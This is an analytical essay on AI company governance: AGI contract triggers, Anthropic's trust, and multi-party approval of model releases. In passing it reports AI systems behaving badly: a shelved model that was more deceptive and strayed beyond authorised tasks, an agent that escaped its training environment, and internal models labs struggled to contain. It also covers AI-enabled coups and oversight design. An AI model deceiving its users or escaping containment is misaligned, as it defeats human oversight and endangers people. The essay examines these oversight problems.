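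The companies also reduced the effects of an AGI finding. If the panel agreed that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's revenue-share agreement with Microsoft would end. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to sell access to OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. But it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". Its research rights, which covered OpenAI's confidential development methods, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

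Those research rights included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. A company may keep its most powerful model internal for months, so these rights were the part of the agreement that dealt most directly with a newly transformative system. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property for this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The contract therefore had two capability triggers, the declaration and the compute thresholds, and only the thresholds were numbers that an engineer could check.

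The arrangement soon came under strain. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in connection with a cloud deal. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the cloud deal but took no legal action. Instead, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Willison dates to 27 February, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. They did not publish the definition, so outsiders did not learn what would trigger the clause.

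Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. Under the terms announced on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is now capped. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

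Willison and Directions on Microsoft both take the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. They are almost certainly right about the payments. But the announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or the research rights, so the rule that research rights end when the panel verifies AGI may still be in force. If it is, Microsoft could still lose access to OpenAI's methods and internal models when AGI is verified, but not its revenue share.

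The amendment removed an event that nobody could define and substituted a date, 2031, and a cap on payments. Any judge can establish whether either has been reached.

### Why one side declares early and the other pays to stop it

The clause's history makes sense as a bargain over OpenAI's option to declare AGI. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft 10 units a year for five years, declaring AGI ends the payments, and AGI will arrive at the end of the fourth year. An honest declaration would save OpenAI the last payment of 10 units, while declaring AGI today would save all five, or 50 units. A purely financial OpenAI would wait only if it expected lawsuits and lost trust to cost more than the extra 40 units.

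If the definition is vague, executives could sincerely prefer whichever reading saved 40 units, so the company would not have to lie. Because the payments are a share of revenue, they grow as the models improve, and the temptation is greatest when a declaration is most plausible.

Microsoft would collect 50 units without the clause. With it, Microsoft would collect 40 if OpenAI is honest and nothing if OpenAI declares at once. If both companies put the chance of an immediate declaration at one half, Microsoft expects to collect 20 with the clause, so it would pay up to 30 to remove it. But OpenAI expects to save 30 by keeping the clause and would not accept less, so on these numbers alone, neither side gains from a deal.

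The cost of a dispute changes that. Suppose an early declaration leads to a dispute that costs each company 8 units in legal fees and disrupted business, even though the declaration stands. If the chance of a dispute is one in two, each company expects to lose another 4 units. Microsoft will now pay up to 34 to remove the clause, and OpenAI will accept anything above 26. At a price of 30, both are 4 units better off. Their joint gain is the chance of a dispute multiplied by its total cost, so an ambiguous trigger is worth removing even when one side benefits from it. A real dispute could cost far more than legal fees, because Microsoft would hesitate to build data centres and products around models it might suddenly lose.

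An expert panel addresses the same problem by making false declarations less likely to succeed. If the panel would approve only one in ten, declaring early is worth 4 units on average instead of 40, and the embarrassment of a rejection could easily outweigh that. But a panel doesn't help when a company has reached AGI and prefers not to declare it, for instance because a declaration would bring in regulators.

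The deals fit this account, though they don't prove it. In October 2025 Microsoft supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business, while OpenAI accepted the panel and agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could not end, while OpenAI got a cap and an end date on those payments and the freedom to sell through other clouds. The end date was valuable to OpenAI because the October terms would have continued the revenue share until AGI arrived, however long that took. Each agreement combined many terms, so nobody outside the companies can say what the AGI clause alone was worth.

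### If the clause had still stood in September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company had reached AGI. By then, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right, though they might have under the earlier terms.

Under the 2019 arrangement, Brockman's opinion would have changed nothing by itself, but the board could have adopted it at a single meeting. Microsoft would then have had to persuade a court that GPT-6 Astra did not meet the Charter's definition. Both sides could have cited Astra's uneven test scores as evidence, and OpenAI would have held the model during the case. OpenAI would probably have used the threat of a board decision to get better terms rather than carrying it out.

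Under the profit-based definition, the dispute would have been about a business forecast. The reported wording sets no period in which the systems must be able to earn the $100 billion, and a successful product can earn almost any sum given enough time. Whoever chose the period would have had a good deal of control over whether the systems met the definition.

The October 2025 version would have required a formal declaration from OpenAI and then a finding by the panel. If the panel had agreed, the revenue share would have ended. Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity immediately and its research rights more than four years early, but it would have kept its rights to Astra and later models through 2032. The research rights may have covered the stronger internal model that OpenAI credited with a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, so Microsoft could have lost access to that model while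 remaining free to sell Astra.

No version of the AGI clause would have paused the training of either model, delayed a release or given the public a say. Aghion and Bolton's contracts maximise the combined gains of an entrepreneur and an investor, and the clause likewise divided rights between two companies. It could affect safety only indirectly, by determining how many companies held the most capable models. If OpenAI alone had held AGI, one fewer company would have been under commercial pressure to sell it, but one fewer would also have known enough to object. Which effect matters more depends on how much one trusts OpenAI's board.

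### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter also has a capability trigger, but OpenAI would lose by invoking this one. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about late-stage AGI development becoming a race without enough time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". When Willison checked in April 2026, the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019.

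The idea addresses the risk that two developers racing to finish first will both cut safety testing that each would have preferred to do. If the one behind drops out and lends its researchers and computers to the leader, the leader can slow down without being overtaken.

But OpenAI made itself the judge of whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close to success. The estimate of closeness is hard to check even in hindsight, because a project with a 60% chance of success still fails four times in ten. Unlike the AGI clause, this one also gives OpenAI a reason not to declare that the conditions have been met. If staying in the race gives it a 30% chance of a prize worth 100 units, and assisting the winner would bring it 10, an honest declaration lowers its expected gain from 30 units to 10. A company with that incentive will find reasons to doubt that its rival is close,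 or that its rival is careful enough.

The Charter's promise applies only if another project is getting to AGI before OpenAI. If OpenAI reached AGI in September 2026, as Brockman's view of Astra implies, no rival could still meet that condition. If it did not, the promise could still apply to any developer that might be ahead. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since it presents itself as safety-conscious and its business plan centres on AI that improves itself. OpenAI would still have to concede that Anthropic was both ahead and trustworthy. Even then, it might reasonably argue that a third company, less careful than either, would benefit most if OpenAI withdrew.

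The strongest argument for the promise is that an employee or director of OpenAI who thinks the race has become too dangerous can cite it, and executives would then have to explain why its condition had not been met. This is useful, but it relies on pressure and conscience. The promise is a public statement of intent addressed to unnamed future projects, and probably none of them could enforce it as a contract.

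OpenAI could make the promise firmer by signing an agreement with a named rival before either knew which would be ahead. Each could promise to assist the other, and an outside panel with access to both companies could decide when the condition was met. A company that doesn't know whether it will lead or follow has much less reason to skew the condition in its own favor. The two would need advice on antitrust law first, because regulators tend to object when competitors agree to stop competing.

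### Notice before a model changes hands

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation has a trigger that requires much less. Anthropic must give the Long-Term Benefit Trust advance warning of certain actions, which it described when announcing the trust in 2023 as those that "could significantly alter the corporation or its business". Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the arrangement as outside counsel, describe the actions in similarly general terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

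*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, gives a more specific account. It describes the certificate after its September 2026 amendment and lists two examples: a transfer of a majority of the shares, and Anthropic "transferring a sufficiently capable model". The quoted words are a paraphrase of the certificate, and they leave important questions open: how capable is sufficient, who measures it, how much warning the trustees get, and whether a transfer includes placing a copy of the weights on a cloud partner's computers or only handing over ownership. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before its stock-market listing, so the clause may have changed in November.

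*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis from the website AI Lab Watch, found that the trust gets five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. If the notice period for transferring a model is similar, the trustees would have less than a week to understand the model, the recipient and the terms, and then to act. By comparison, METR's outside study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks.

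Advance notice of a transfer lets the trustees use their existing powers before it happens. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no vote on matters put to shareholders generally, but it can elect and remove most of the directors. If warned in time, the trustees could question those directors, ask them to block the transfer, or replace them. Without warning, they could dismiss directors only after the recipient had the file. The trustees can also request information reasonably related to the trust's purpose, though Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect confidential customer information.

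A veto would be stronger than a notice clause because the transfer could not go ahead until the trustees agreed. Under a notice clause, the transfer goes ahead unless someone stops it in time, so it could happen just because the trustees are travelling, divided or confused. That is a serious weakness, since copying a model's weights is hard to undo.

But requiring notice has an advantage over requiring consent. As with the AGI clause, the more a company stands to lose from a trigger, the harder it will look for reasons to think the trigger hasn't been met. Suppose Anthropic sees a 40% chance that a model counts as sufficiently capable, and would lose 5 units in lawsuits and lost trust if it skipped a required step. The expected loss from skipping the step is then 2. The loss from sending a notice might be 0.1, so Anthropic sends it even though the model probably falls short. If the clause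 required consent, and there was a one-in-five chance that the trustees would refuse a deal worth 50, the expected loss from asking would be 10. Anthropic would then have a reason to decide that the model didn't qualify, and the trustees might not be told about it.

Notice also lets the trustees respond in proportion to their concerns. With a bare veto they can only approve or refuse, and trustees who understand much less than the managers will usually approve, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. They then share responsibility for the deal and will find it harder to object later. Trustees who have only received notice can ask for tighter security at the recipient, or for a delay, without endorsing the deal. A confident veto holder could bargain for the same things, but would have to be willing to block the transfer if the bargaining failed.

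The clause is also reasonably hard for managers to remove. In the version that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined, changing the provisions on the trust's special shares required large majorities of the stockholders and at least 75% of the board. The board was planned to have five seats at the time, so a change would have needed four directors' votes. Once the trust had filled three seats, at least two of the directors it had chosen would have had to agree.

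However, the clause covers only transfers. A company can train a more powerful model, use it for its own research or sell access to it over the internet without transferring it to anyone. In the hypothetical laboratory's week, such a clause would not have required the managers to tell a trustee that they were still training the model or already using it.

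## Requiring several people or bodies to approve

Under multi-party sign-off, a decision takes effect only if several named people or bodies approve it, so it does not go ahead if they do nothing. By contrast, if Anthropic notifies its trustees of a transfer and they do nothing, the transfer goes ahead.

Weaker arrangements often sound like approval requirements. A decision-maker can reject an adviser's recommendation. A duty to consult obliges the decision-maker to ask for someone's opinion but gives that person no vote, and a company can sometimes satisfy a duty to notify after it has acted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines all of these with approval requirements. Outside reviewers advise on the company's risk reports. The board must approve changes to the policy, including its rules on outside review, but only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic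 chooses outside reviewers, it consults the board and needs the trust's approval.

### What extra approvers are worth

Suppose three people review the same model, and each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether the model is dangerous or safe. If all three must approve, a dangerous model gets through only when all of them are wrong, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. But a safe model is blocked if any of them is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time.

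If approval from any two of the three reviewers is enough, a dangerous model gets through when two or three of them are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Blocking a safe model also takes at least two wrong reviewers, so the chance of that is 2.8% too.

Most of this benefit depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all three rely on the same flawed test, they are wrong together, and both error rates return to 10%, the same as for a single reviewer. Even if they share a single verdict in only one case in ten and judge independently in the rest, a unanimity rule lets a dangerous model through 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.09% of the time, about eleven times as often as when they always judge independently.

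| Cases in which reviewers share one verdict | All must approve: dangerous model released | All must approve: safe model blocked | Any two suffice: either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| One in ten | 1.1% | 25.4% | 3.5% |
| Half | 5.1% | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The better rule depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose again that blocking a safe model loses 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one loses 200, and that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. If the reviewers are independent, unanimity loses about 267 units in total and a two-thirds vote about 307. The two-thirds vote becomes the better rule if releasing a dangerous model does less than about 171 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A pandemic would easily exceed that ratio, but many lesser harms would not.

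By contrast, a company that bears only 10 of the 200 units would lose 145 units with a single reviewer, 41 with a two-thirds vote and 258 with unanimity. So even a selfish company should want more than one reviewer, but it has good reason not to give each of them a veto.

### Same employer, same shares, same report

Approvers inside one company are far from independent. They usually read the same report, so if the evaluation team tested the model badly, all of them will underestimate it, even if they are honest. Many also own shares in the company, which makes them more likely to wrongly clear a model than to wrongly block one. A junior approver may go along with a senior one who can affect their career.

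An outsider with separate evidence can therefore help more than several extra colleagues, even if the outsider is less accurate. Suppose a company's own approvers always agree and are wrong 10% of the time. Adding a colleague who reads the same report changes nothing. Adding an outsider who is independently wrong 30% of the time cuts the release of dangerous models from 10% to 3%, but raises the share of safe models blocked from 10% to 37%.

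Adding approvers can also make each one less careful, because everyone assumes that someone else has checked. If carelessness makes each of three reviewers wrong 40% of the time, a two-thirds vote releases 35% of dangerous models, which is much worse than one careful reviewer would do. Requiring unanimity still releases only 6.4% of dangerous models, but it blocks 78% of safe ones, and a company would soon abandon such a rule.

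When several people must approve a model, a company can keep responsibility clear by having each approver answer a different question and sign the answer. One might certify the protections against biological misuse, and another the security of the model's weights. Anthropic allows something similar for outside reviews, where different experts can review different sections of a risk report. But then only one person checks each question, so the company gets no second opinion on it.

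Requiring unanimity is also slow. If three approvers each independently have an 80% chance of answering within a week, the chance that all three do is only 51%, while the chance that at least two do is 90%. Speed matters most when a company needs to stop something, so it can let any one approver pause a model but require all of them to agree before it resumes.

### Anthropic's two approvers

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. Other staff criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide on both the assessment and the company's plans for developing or deploying its models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the papers afterwards.

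So the normal procedure has two approvers, both managers. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of the policy, criticized the protocol because it "isn't much more than CEO and RSO decide" and suggested strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious alternative. The commentary's description is still fair for ordinary decisions. The officer can formally refuse to approve, but is a member of staff, and refusing a chief executive takes some courage.

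Anthropic might conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry but go ahead largely because rivals' models would pose much of that risk anyway. If this comparison plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, in addition to the usual approvers. A wider vote makes sense here, since every company in a race can use the same excuse. But someone has to judge whether the comparison played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If Anthropic argued mainly from low absolute risk and mentioned rivals only in passing, it would not need the extra approvals.

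Anthropic also doesn't go through the whole procedure for every release. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The requirements for internal use are weaker. If Anthropic finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis, and researchers could be using the model throughout. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, but the policy gives neither the board nor the trust a vote at that point.

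The policy's rules for Anthropic's most capable models may now apply. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the policy just before its stock-market listing. It also repeats a claim that the wording in Anthropic's prospectus changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met" the threshold for accelerated AI research. This account is third-hand, but it fits METR's finding that the models were very close to the threshold in the summer.

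If the report is right, the policy's rule on outside reviews now applies, but a model crossing the threshold doesn't in itself give anyone outside management a vote. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development until it has a strong safety case, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition will seldom hold.

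### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework separates advice from approval more sharply. Staff document a model's capabilities and safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and one person, the chief executive or a delegate, accepts or rejects the recommendation. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also let the company's leadership decide without the group, so the group could not block a release by failing to reach a view. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

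OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level, and during development too for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have really changed and say publicly what it is doing. At Anthropic, by contrast, relying heavily on rivals' behaviour means that more people or bodies have to approve.

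Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, when a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the critical levels for AI research. The February 2025 version of the framework named three councils that might review a plan, including the AGI Safety Council. A council could give a model several separate reviewers, but all of them would work for the same group of companies.

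| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Internal experts | Internal testers, then the Safety Advisory Group | Internal staff |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance body |
| Who else can stop it | Board | Board | Senior management of Google and Alphabet |
| If the company relies on rivals' behaviour | Board and trust must also approve | Company may relax its requirements and say so | Company presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry |
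| Internal use | Published analysis within 30 days of finding much greater risk | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Review of large-scale use past a research threshold |

None of the three companies normally needs an outsider's approval to release a model. The boards can intervene at any time, as they can in any Delaware company, but they have to know there is something to stop.

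### The test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint safety board, with members from both companies, to review and approve OpenAI's most capable models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Kevin Roose reported the test in the New York Times in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small trial had included results from an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed the trial beforehand.

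OpenAI's own directors learned of the test by luck. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an employee told one of them about it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

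The joint board did not review the Indian test because nobody asked it to. The calculations for three reviewers assume that they see every model, but skipping the vote even occasionally matters more than almost any feature of the voting rule. If a company bypasses three independent reviewers in one case out of twenty, dangerous models get through about 5.1% of the time instead of 0.1% when approval must be unanimous.

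Software can make a required approval harder to skip. In 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans under which staff would get only temporary access to model weights, after giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. Anyone who ignored such a rule would also have to get past the software that enforces it. Microsoft had no such obstacle in India, because it could already run the model. But these controls only limit who can access the weights, and an approved user may still do something with the model that the approver did not expect.

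### One release stopped and another allowed

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

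This is good evidence that an internal process can stop a valuable product, but weaker evidence for requiring several parties to approve, because OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to one person. A chief executive who takes the safety team's advice can produce the same result as a team with a veto, and the two arrangements differ only when the chief executive and the team disagree. OpenAI also kept the model after shelving the release.

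Earlier that month OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, even though it had classified the model as Critical for cybersecurity. The April 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. If OpenAI followed that framework, Altman or his delegate heard from the Safety Advisory Group and decided that restricting the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers was enough, and the board chose not to reverse the decision. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, so it may have applied a newer rule.

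OpenAI's decisions to release the model with the highest cyber rating and hold back its successor were consistent, because the models posed different problems. A company can keep a dangerous ability away from most customers, but it is much harder to write access rules for a model that deceives the people it is working for, since trusted users are exposed to the deception too. Outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's own judgment that the limits on GPT-6 Astra were sufficient.

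### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

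Anthropic's point is a serious problem for any procedure centred on release. If a company decides never to release its best model, a rule for approving releases does not apply to it, even though the model may still write the code for its successor. Axios' report does not establish how many employees have these doubts, or whether they are right. But it shows that people with access to the evidence disagree, and a process with one or two approvers can hide that disagreement from the board.

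Six days later Amodei announced a delay at an earlier stage. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The quoted passage concerns training, and delaying the next model's training does not stop anyone from using existing models.

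The decision still had practical effects. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster.

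Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused training before. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment.

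Managers could stop training quickly because they didn't need several approvals. The procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI are weaker for resuming training, because the same managers can usually decide when to restart. Requiring outside approval to restart would keep stopping fast and add a check when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) proposes extending sign-off to high-stakes internal uses. It argues that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. In the past, people who tried this needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. AI systems that did the same work would remove that obstacle. Requiring several people to approve the most dangerous uses would restore some of the need for cooperation.

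At its threshold for automated research, Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round a company's internal usage rules. Like the policy's other industry-wide recommendations, this is not a promise.

A committee could not approve every internal use of a model, but it would only need to review the high-stakes ones. If a laboratory ran 2,000 substantial research jobs a day and automatically flagged one in 200 as high-stakes, three people spending half an hour each on each of the ten flagged jobs would use 15 hours of staff time a day, which a large laboratory could easily spare. Choosing what to flag is harder. Removing a model's safeguards is easy to recognise, while a plan to manipulate an election might look like ordinary market research until someone reads it closely.

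### Approval across companies

Some proposals would bring rival companies into the decision, because employees of different companies are less likely to make the same mistakes than two people in one company. On the day Amodei announced his delay, Altman and Brockman called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

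OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next word fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until the companies agree on a checker, each would judge its own safeguards, much as it does now.

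Amodei favours legislation that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait for each new model that "advances the frontier". A wait does not itself require anyone's approval, but it would give approvers time to examine the model. Ninety days would be long enough for a study like METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, but 14 days is less than half the time that Anthropic gives an outside reviewer just to comment on a risk report.

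The usual objection is that careful companies would fall behind. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in this race, and a company with a three-month lead would lose it by waiting 90 days alone. If every American company waited, their order would stay roughly the same, so among them the objection applies mostly to a company acting alone. The objection is stronger when the competitors are foreign. Amodei says the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and two 90-day waits a year would take up about six months. The real loss would be smaller, because a company could still sell the new model and do other research during the wait.

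*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a podcast's account that the two companies reached the contract stage of a deal to run safety tests on each other's models, then abandoned it for unknown reasons. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, later called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Nothing in the podcast's account suggests that either company would have had a veto.

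Ehsan gives plausible reasons why lawyers might object, but no evidence that they ended the deal. A rival that tests a model learns its strengths and how its safeguards fail, and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). These are good reasons to be careful about rivals in particular. Leaks are a weaker objection to adding a few neutral approvers, because Anthropic already shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each of 200 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18.1%, and five more readers would raise it only to 18.5%.

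Liability is another problem. If a company received a written warning from a rival and released the model anyway, people injured by the model could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous". Ehsan thinks cross-testing would have to be compulsory, because a company that joined voluntarily would create evidence against itself that companies outside the scheme would avoid. But the written warnings are also much of the scheme's value. Directors can normally rely on their own officers' reports, and doing so would be harder to defend after a competent outsider had told them in writing that the reports were wrong.

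Giving rivals a veto would create worse incentives. A company could block a safe model to protect its own sales, or two companies could review each other's models leniently, each expecting the same in return. Ehsan warns that two dominant laboratories could certify each other in a way that keeps out smaller competitors and does little for safety.

Independent evaluators who work inside the company avoid some of these problems. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators access like that of employees and has begun working with them. They have no competing model to protect, and they can collect evidence while a model is still in training instead of waiting for management's report. That would address the shared-evidence problem better than requiring another executive's approval. However, their access does not include a vote,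 so Anthropic could still go ahead over their objections.

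## Trustees who choose the directors at Anthropic

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust see much less of the models than the embedded evaluators do, but they choose most of the directors, who can overrule any manager in the company.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally answer only to shareholders, so they are more likely to lose their seats for sacrificing too much profit than for sacrificing too much safety. In 2023 Anthropic presented the trust as a way to correct this imbalance when the consequences of the company's decisions would "reach far beyond Anthropic".

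### One share, four seats

The trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's prospectus, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that they hold four of the seven seats. The founders normally choose the other three directors through their own special share, so public investors normally elect none.

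The Class T share pays no dividend and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder matters. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that it also has no expiry date. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic combined the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. This did not change the trust's power because it already held all of them.

Morley and colleagues set the trust up as a purpose trust. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue the trustees for neglecting their interests, but a purpose trust serves a stated aim, so its founding agreement has to say who can enforce it. The company can enforce this one, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Although the trust's aim is humanity's long-term benefit, the agreement gives members of the public no right to sue the trustees for neglecting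 it.

### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence technology.

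According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees own no Anthropic equity and are independent of its management and investors. But the founders helped choose the initial trustees, who then chose others. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

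A trustee who owns no shares in Anthropic may still hope to work there. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). If trustees can move straight into senior jobs at the company, some will have a reason to stay on good terms with the managers they are supposed to check, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he went easy on them. Requiring former trustees to wait two years before taking such a job would remove most of that temptation.

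Cuéllar's departure also left the trust with only three trustees until Stubbs joined in October. During those two months Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation and prepared to sell shares to the public.

### From a trustee to a decision about one model

Trustees have no general right to hear about a model before its release, and they normally receive the risk report only after management has decided. Kahn says trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks, so managers may well consult them earlier about an important model, but trustees depend on being told about it.

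The trustees have narrow formal powers over the business. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trust and its trustees authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which is true in a few cases, such as when Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify a risk. For an ordinary release, the trust has to work through the board.

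A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release must persuade the other trustees, who must persuade or replace directors. The directors must then win a vote, and the chief executive must pass the order to the staff who run the model.

| Step | If people are informed and willing | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees learn of the problem | Same day | Up to six months |
| Trustees agree on what to do | One to three days | Two weeks or more |
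| Directors vote for it | One to three days | About five months, if the trust has to find a new director |
| Chief executive complies | Same day | Weeks or months, if the board has to find a successor |
| Staff carry out the order | Minutes or hours | Days |

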